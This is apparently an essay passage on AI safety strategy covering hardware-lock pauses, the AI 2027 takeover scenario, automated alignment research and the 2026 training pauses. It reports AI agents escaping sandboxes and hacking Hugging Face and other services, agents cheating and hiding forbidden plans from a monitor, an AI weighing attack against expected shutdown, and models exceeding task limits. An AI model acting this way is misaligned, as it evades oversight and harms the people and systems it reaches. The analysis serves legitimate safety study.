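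Somebody would still have to make manufacturers install the lock, and inspectors would have to look for chips without it. So the soft pause brings back a limited world authority, with power over one kind of hardware. This doesn't quite contradict Buterin's position, because he objects most strongly to a body that would own the most powerful AI, and the signatories wouldn't own any. He also rejects the idea that the United States should win the race and then force limits on China, and says any limits should apply equally to everyone.

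One critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Buterin agreed that it would be very difficult but thought other ways of pausing would be even harder. Countries would make the crucial decision in advance, when they agreed to put the lock in the hardware. Anyone who wanted to break the pause later would have to spend months preparing to manufacture new chips, instead of secretly turning old ones back on.

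This deals well with cheating but not with governments that refuse to take part, because it assumes that the major powers have already agreed. A government that foresaw a pause could also stockpile unlocked chips. Months of preparation are short compared with a two-year pause. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and they would have the motive and the money to order their own chips.

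The soft pause would also create an overhang, because the idle chips would still exist. Computing power would jump tenfold to a hundredfold as soon as the signatures resumed, and researchers would have had time to find better algorithms. Dangerous AI might therefore arrive less than two years later than otherwise. If the overhang didn't shorten the delay, defenders would gain 100 to 200 units of safety work at the earlier example's rate of 100 units a year. Buterin expects far more, because he thinks a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. But an all-or-nothing rule would also take computing power from the people designing vaccines or checking software, though work on filters and lamps could continue.

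Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects that a task that needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so the time these measures gain is useful only if people use it to build defences.

### Against a superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a hard test for d/acc. In its worse ending, a superintelligence secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

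In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario gives enormous new powers to one side only. The same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. Continuous genetic sequencing of the air could then detect the scenario's diseases before they had spread everywhere.

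Buterin's critics reply that the second strongest AI might not be on our side. If companies train all the leading systems with similar methods and data, those systems may share the same faults and cooperate with one another, and people who relied on them to design defences could get poor ones. Buterin concedes that his plan depends on local authorities whose security the hostile AI doesn't already control, and on that AI being unable to hack every defence at once or persuade people that they don't need any. Filters installed before such an AI exists would largely avoid sabotage, which is a reason to start with defences that don't need advanced AI.

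Buterin is also sceptical that defence would win outright. He leaves mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and mosquito-sized drones out of his biological argument, though he thinks neither could give an attacker a sudden, complete victory. He hopes for deterrence, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that could partly fail.

How well defences deter an AI from attacking depends on what it expects if it does nothing. Suppose it values a successful attack at 1 and a failed one at 0. It attacks only if its chance of success is greater than the value it places on peace. If peace is worth 0.9 to it, defences that cut its chance of success from 99 to 80 per cent are enough to deter it. If it expects people to shut it down soon, peace may be worth only 0.1, and the defences would have to bring its chance below 10 per cent. Deterrence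 is therefore weakest when people are about to correct the system.

Buterin defends his general optimism by arguing that one generation of technology often repairs the damage of the last if people make the effort. He points out that London's smog cleared and the ozone layer is recovering. But people had years to notice and respond to those problems, and they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. The ozone layer is also recovering because of the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. That example supports slowing dangerous technology at least as much as speeding up defences.

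Buterin's wish for a strong second-placed AI could itself accelerate AI development. He thinks hostility to openly released models has become riskier, because defence is hopeless when one developer is far ahead of everyone else. Wider access would help others keep up, but also help them compete. He does not say that advancing the most capable AI is good merely because the results are open, and he still wants superintelligence to come later.

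### Who pays, and who gets paid

A defensive product can protect people well and still speed up AI through its revenue. If a hospital pays a frontier developer to check its software, the money can go towards training the next general model, whereas money spent on air filters goes to a filter manufacturer. Much of what Buterin wants in cyber and information defence would also rely on AI, including a personal AI that warns its owner about scams and manipulation. He would like that AI to be open and to run on people's own devices, which would send less money to the largest companies, though someone would still have to train it.

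Markets may underfund the defences that are most separate from AI. Clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through, so no single passenger has much reason to pay for it. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that the pursuit of profit won't lead to the right technologies by itself. He later proposed liability and new ways of funding public goods. In one of these, which he calls deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models use a sample of their judgments to estimate how much every other project contributed.

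So far the money has come largely from donors. A windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021 paid for Balvi, which funds open-source defences against airborne disease. By the end of 2023 it had supported research on far-UVC light, and air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States. It had also supported several vaccine projects and EPIWATCH, which looks for early signs of epidemics in public data. Balvi began this work before Buterin coined the term d/acc, so it was not created in response to the term.

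The label has since attracted investors and organisers. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, ran a defensive acceleration programme. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the company paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each one's company. In November 2024 Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, held a one-day summit on d/acc. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024) included Buterin and Robin Hanson, who doubts that the world is as vulnerable as Bostrom fears.

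When Buterin reviewed progress in January 2025, he listed open-source vaccines, wider interest in indoor air, Community Notes and zero-knowledge proofs in government identity schemes. Many of these came from others acting for their own reasons. He admitted that the leading projects in most of his chosen fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. The soft pause remains a proposal.

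## Using AI to do AI safety research

Air filters protect people without any help from better AI. Automated alignment research is at the other extreme, because it depends directly on AI capability. Its supporters want to build AI that can do alignment research and have it solve the problems that people haven't, which requires AI that is good at research.

### Two reasons to automate safety research

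OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out the best-known version of the plan. Methods such as human-feedback training rely on people judging a model's behaviour, and OpenAI expected people wouldn't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. A new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, would therefore build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work, and automated tools would search for problems in the model's behaviour and internals. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far.

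OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since published experiments on the same idea.

An AI that matched a human alignment researcher would probably also match a human capability researcher, because both jobs involve reading papers, writing code and running experiments on models. A company following the Superalignment plan could therefore present almost any gain in capability as a step towards safety.

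In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave a different reason for automating safety work. They thought it plausible that AI would speed up AI research so much that people would have very little time to notice new dangers. Efforts to reduce risk, they wrote, "must also ultimately be significantly accelerated through AI assistance". They expected AI to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research, and warned that the handover would be a period of higher risk. They said developers could adapt their approach to build an AI safety researcher, though that wasn't its main aim.

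The two reasons affect the speed of AI differently. Building a more capable model to get an automated safety researcher makes that capability arrive sooner, while using an existing model for safety work speeds up AI little or not at all. In the formula S − rt, which subtracts the safety work lost to earlier arrival from the safety work gained, t could be large in the first case and close to zero in the second.

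### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

Anthropic has tried the second approach. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They reported that the agents did better than human researchers, and argued that alignment had far too few people to pursue all its promising ideas.

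A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
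|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Secretly acquires resources or does harm for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
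| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent spent about half an hour training a small open model on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and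 the agents read one another's scores and code before trying again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 40 to 70 per cent would have closed half the gap to 100. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five benchmarks, which falls sharply if a method does badly on one of them. If a method closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps, the ordinary average would be 57 per cent but the geometric mean would be 40.

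The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. It usually improved results in Petri, an automated audit that holds longer conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

### Against 28 human researchers

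Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with two and a half years' experience on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost around $960, not counting the chips or the monitors. At $150 an hour, a single human idea could cost $1,200.

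Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents made roughly 150 attempts to fix each failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to outscore the human ideas.

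The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck varied their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. Testing the winner on an unseen benchmark guards against this, but the comparison with humans used the benchmarks on which the agents had been trying to improve scores.

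Anthropic's summary makes the contrast look larger by comparing the 85 per cent of the deception gap that Claude closed with 20 per cent for human researchers. The 20 per cent is an average over six people's proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the best human proposal closed roughly 65 to 70 per cent of the gap.

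The agents mostly refined known ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. People had already chosen the failures and built the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could continue to build benchmarks while agents search for methods, which people would then refine.

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods because agents had cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. The monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. It relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do this.

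In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is closer to the real plan, in which each model aligns a stronger successor, but the two models scored almost the same on a common capability index (156 and 158). Another limitation is that Petri audits both guided the search and supplied the final score. Anthropic calls the winning method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that procedure presumably has to address far more than ten failures.

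The experiment itself can hardly have made dangerous AI arrive sooner, because Opus 4.8 already existed and the training runs were tiny. But Chen and colleagues used their capability tests only to reject methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and would have accepted a method that made it better. They also released their software, and a developer could replace the deception tests with programming tests and keep most of the rest. Reducing reward hacking and hallucination would make AI agents more useful to customers and to capability researchers, which is Nielsen's complaint about alignment work in general.

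### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Companies use the same kinds of agent to build their next models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic found no area where it works fully autonomously.

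All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic drew on its own records, including staff messages, and said in its September post that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

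Leading a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter faster, because the remaining work can hold everything up. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast unless AI also helped with the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In its August risk report the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is another self-reported estimate.

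Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether this help could feed on itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or computing power. In their basic model, this happens if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when existing algorithms get 1 per cent better. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term is AI's contribution, where b is how much 1 per cent better algorithms raise AI capability, and c is how much 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement.

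With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down unless companies keep adding people or chips. If AI becomes twice as helpful to researchers, so that c is 1, the total rises to 1.2 and progress speeds up on its own. The speedup might not last, because a shortage of data, chips or human judgment could reduce c again.

Cunningham and colleagues applied this to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reported gains in engineers' productivity, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. So the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, though the figure seems to be rising. In a note that METR (2026)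 published in July, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Research still gets faster below the threshold. At a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded, a model five points better would make research about 54 per cent more productive.

### When everything goes four times as fast

Suppose that, without help from AI, researchers would need 10 years to make advanced AI safe and 8 years to reach dangerous capability. Safety would come two years too late. If AI made both kinds of research four times as fast, safety would take 2.5 years and dangerous capability would take 2. The ratio would still be 1.25, and safety would still be late, though by six months instead of two years.

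Parliaments don't work four times as fast, however. A law that takes three years to pass would have come into force five years before dangerous AI, but now comes into force a year after it. In this example, if capability research speeds up by a factor of more than 8/3, or about 2.7, dangerous AI arrives before the law takes effect, however fast safety research goes.

At the earlier example's rate of 100 units of safety work a year, people would do 800 units in 8 years. Automated research, at 400 units a year, would do the same amount in 2 years. But delaying dangerous AI by a month would then matter four times as much, because it would add about 33 units of safety work instead of 8.

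In this example, dangerous AI arrives six years sooner because companies automated capability research. If they would have done that anyway, refusing to automate safety research would make matters worse, because safety would be 10 years away and dangerous AI 2 years away. Automating safety research therefore makes sense once capability research has sped up, but it is a poor reason to speed up capability research.

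The table adds two ways of getting safety finished first.

| What happens | Safety ready after | Dangerous AI after | Is a 3-year law in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10 years | 8 years | Yes |
| Both four times as fast | 2.5 years | 2 years | No |
| Safety six times as fast, capability four times | 1.7 years | 2 years | No |
| Both four times as fast, with a two-year stop in capability work | 2.5 years | 4 years | Yes |

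### Giving safety more of the AI labour

In this example, safety research has to speed up at least 1.25 times as much as capability research to finish in time. A developer could try to do this by assigning more agents to safety. Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles progress. If progress instead grows with the square root of labour, safety would need 1.25², or about 1.6, times the AI labour that produced its fourfold speed-up.

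A little evidence suggests that safety already gets more than its usual share of AI-driven research. In one week in July 2026, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for all AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of what it used for AI-driven research. Multiplying 12 per cent by 1.6 gives about 19 per cent, which seems possible. But the figures cover a single week, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety.

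They also mean that about 88 per cent of the computing for AI-driven research went to other things, and a company under competitive pressure has good reason to keep it that way. Even a generous promise can become a small share of a company's computing power. OpenAI promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share would fall as OpenAI acquired more. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If a company's total grew that fast, a fifth of today's computing power would be just over 1 per cent of the total after two years.

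More agents may also end up waiting for chips to run their experiments on, or for people to check the results.

### Choosing work that is easy to check

AI research goes fastest when a computer can score the results. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks existed for them, and each experiment took about half an hour. Their results suggest that agents can already greatly speed up safety research that a computer can score.

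*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard for people to supervise. Even if the AI agents doing the research were honest and trying to help, they could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with a serious mistake in it that neither they nor people noticed. Developers would then trust the model because of the research, which could be worse than knowing they had no solution.

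Such mistakes could accumulate if each model helps to align its successor. If each handover had a 10 per cent chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one such error in five handovers would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Capability researchers face less of this problem because they can see their mistake when a program runs no faster or a model fails a mathematics test.

Checking can also take a long time. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which they say may make alignment improve more slowly than capability. If each of their 150 attempts to fix a failure had needed a week-long test, five agents each running one test at a time would have taken 30 weeks instead of two days.

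Better ways of checking could change this. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Shah and colleagues want AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. But safety researchers can't yet assume that AI will speed up their work as much as it speeds up capability research. If it speeds up safety work less, the original two-year shortfall grows relative to the time available.

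### Stopping capability work at a chosen point

Developers could also use AI to speed up both safety and capability research for a while, then stop capability work and leave the agents working on safety. In the example, a two-year stop adds 800 units of safety work, as much as people alone would have done in eight years. The stop is also the only change in the table that leaves time for the law.

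The stop has to come when AI is good enough to do the remaining safety research but not yet dangerous. The August experiment offers some hope that such a point exists, because a model already on the market did useful work on ten known failures. The experiment doesn't show that the same model could handle the fuzzy tasks. If those tasks need an AI capable enough to be dangerous, developers would have to build it first and rely on control measures while it did the research.

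Recognising the right moment would also be hard. Anthropic has already struggled to tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds for biological risk, and faster progress would leave less time for each test.

A ban on training larger models wouldn't be enough, either. The agents doing safety research could also look for better algorithms, and any they found would be ready to use when the ban ended. A developer and its rivals would all have to restrict what their agents worked on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would only change who leads, and has called for a way to slow frontier development that others could verify.

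## The AI training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in 2026, though no treaty or law required it. These pauses are the closest thing yet to a test of whether developers will restrain themselves without a world government.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment. They hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research machines where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume case by case.

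On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead under stricter controls.

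OpenAI's Astra model had no part in the July attack. OpenAI slowed its release because tests suggested that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI's safety framework required the delay, and that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. Karnofsky had doubted that any such policy would make a company slow down significantly, and Astra's delay of a few weeks is a counterexample only if that counts as significant.

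A week after the Astra announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its latest risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's own models had got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and on 31 August the company described narrower pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, had stopped reinforcement learning in the training environments it considered riskier. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

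OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported during the pause that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

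On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company too had put off pretraining its next model, from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January.

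### What the calls for a slowdown ask of governments

Over the summer, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for more coordination on the pace of AI. Anthropic says a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but an industry-wide agreement needs government involvement and a way for outsiders to check it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same. He also wanted governments to support companies in democratic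 countries in jointly limiting the pace of AI, and to seek agreement with authoritarian states where they could verify compliance.

The sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block training as well as release. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks careful developers can make it safe.

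Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and society could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The limits would still cap AI's capability, so they would be a form of containment. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

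A private agreement to slow down might also be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from colluding, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. So even companies that want to slow down together may need permission, which a national government could give.

Getting that help won't be easy. President Trump was sceptical of the calls for a slowdown, and the Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His position is that each company can decide for itself when to wait. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race would use, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman.

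Some critics wanted much more. Writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

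Amodei also wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", as critics of Anthropic had argued for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is not worthwhile if the safety standards at the end of the race are still inadequate.

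### Did the pauses slow the field?

If one company pauses and its rivals don't slow down, the pause delays dangerous AI by the length of the pause or the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If OpenAI would have built it two months before anyone else, a 25-day pause would delay it by 25 days. If OpenAI's lead were one week, the same pause would delay it by only a week, because a rival would then build it first.

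OpenAI's rivals kept going in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. A product launch is poor evidence of whether training has slowed, because the company may have trained the model months earlier. For the same reason, Anthropic's later delay might not affect its products until well into 2027.

Scores on capability tests are also too noisy to show an effect this small. If an index of the best models rises by 15 points a year, a two-week delay would lower it by about 0.6 points. If individual models typically land two points above or below the trend, researchers would need more than 40 releases to distinguish that drop from chance, even if they knew the trend exactly.

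OpenAI has promised to publish another measure, called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time, and a lower perplexity is better. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard. Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining, but OpenAI's pauses affected reinforcement learning. The published series might therefore show a delay like Anthropic's more clearly than OpenAI's own pauses.

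The most direct evidence would be a company's records of when it planned to start each training run and when it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining begins. The post accepts that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risks. Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company, and they could check such dates.

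Without those records, the best estimates come from models of AI progress. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. At the earlier example's rate of 100 units of safety work a year, three days add less than one unit. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than a hundred others. Their work could easily matter more than the delay.

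Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's November announcements. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it. If Anthropic kept this up while AI took over its research, the median delay in Lifland's model would be about two weeks for AI that can do all AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would rise to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement of a model.

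Unlike a single delay, a repeated wait means that the AI helping with research is always somewhat out of date. The rule's weakness is that it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

The new safeguards also slow research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's use takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the use itself. If half of a company's research computing power went to monitored model use, the company would need 10 per cent more in total to do the same research. If its computing power grew fourfold a year, that increase would take log(1.1)/log(4) of a year, or about 25 days. Its research would stay that far behind, a delay as long as OpenAI's two training pauses combined. This estimate is rough, because research also depends on people and ideas.

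### What happens to the chips

The usual objection to a longer pause is that it leaves an overhang of unused chips and know-how. OpenAI's pauses were too short for this to matter much, since computing power that grows fourfold a year grows by only about 4 per cent in 11 days. The overhang would matter more after a year-long pause.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective computing power then grows 12-fold a year. If dangerous AI needs 144 times as much as today's largest run, it is two years away, because 12² is 144. Now suppose every government bans large training runs for the next year.

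If a pause lasts d years, effective computing power normally grows by a factor g each year, and it grows by a factor h each year of the pause, the delay that remains after developers catch up is

d × (1 − log h / log g).

The table applies this to the one-year ban. At "half pace", algorithms improve by a factor of √3 (about 1.7) during the year instead of a factor of 3.

| Supply of chips during the pause | Algorithms during the pause | Lasting delay |
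|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Full pace | None |
| Keeps growing | Half pace | 2.7 months |
| Keeps growing | No progress | 5.3 months |
| Stops growing | Full pace | 6.7 months |
| Stops growing | Half pace | 9.3 months |
| Stops growing | No progress | 12 months |

Developers catch up fully only in the top row, where factories and researchers carry on as if there were no ban. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train a model with 12 times today's effective computing power, and dangerous AI still arrives after two years. Safety researchers have the same two years as they would without a ban, but they spend the first year with today's models and never get to study the intermediate ones.

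Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a ban because researchers couldn't test their ideas at full scale, so the second row is more plausible than the first. If algorithms improve at half pace, stopping chip production as well raises the lasting delay from under three months to over nine. The true delay might be longer, because the table assumes that growth returns to normal at once, whereas idle factories lose staff and suppliers and take time to restart.

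A pause could in principle make dangerous AI arrive sooner. If companies used the money they saved on training to buy extra chips, so that the chip supply grew sixfold during the year, and algorithms kept improving at full pace, h would be 18 and dangerous AI would arrive two months earlier than without the pause. This doesn't seem likely for a long ban, because companies with no new models to sell would have less money and less reason to buy chips.

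Anthropic's delay resembles the cases in the upper rows, since research continues while the large training run is on hold. Lifland estimates that two to three days of the six-week delay remain, a loss of about 94 per cent, though competition from other developers may account for part of that loss.

### Why a late pause could be worth more

In the example, the ban ends a year before dangerous AI would have arrived, so developers have time to catch up. If dangerous AI were only six months away when a one-year ban began, the ban would delay it by at least six months, even with a full overhang, because it couldn't arrive until the ban ended.

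Amodei has another reason for preferring a late slowdown. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. He believes that now that models misbehave in revealing ways, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This view is self-serving, since his company was building those models in 2023, but it fits the earlier point that late safety work may count for more.

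Nick Bostrom (2026) goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today will die of age and illness unless medicine improves enormously, and a superintelligence that went well might save them. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

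An invented example shows why such a pause would be short. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance of ending death from disease. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so a year's delay would deprive that share of people of an 80 per cent chance of rescue. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. If researchers could cut the risk by five points in their first year with a nearly dangerous system, they should wait that year, then go ahead once another year would cut it by only half a point.

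Bostrom's advice therefore combines acceleration with a pause. It depends heavily on not counting people who don't exist yet. If a catastrophe also prevented countless future lives, even a tiny reduction in risk would far outweigh the deaths during a year's delay, and a much longer pause could be justified. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause might do more harm than good, so his paper gives pausing only qualified support.

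### Failures as warnings

Pausing late in AI development requires somebody to recognize that development has reached that stage. Two of the main warnings in 2026 were failures, in July and September, which suggests an uncomfortable argument against safety work. If safety researchers prevent small failures, nobody is alarmed, and developers continue until their systems are powerful enough for the first failure to be a disaster.

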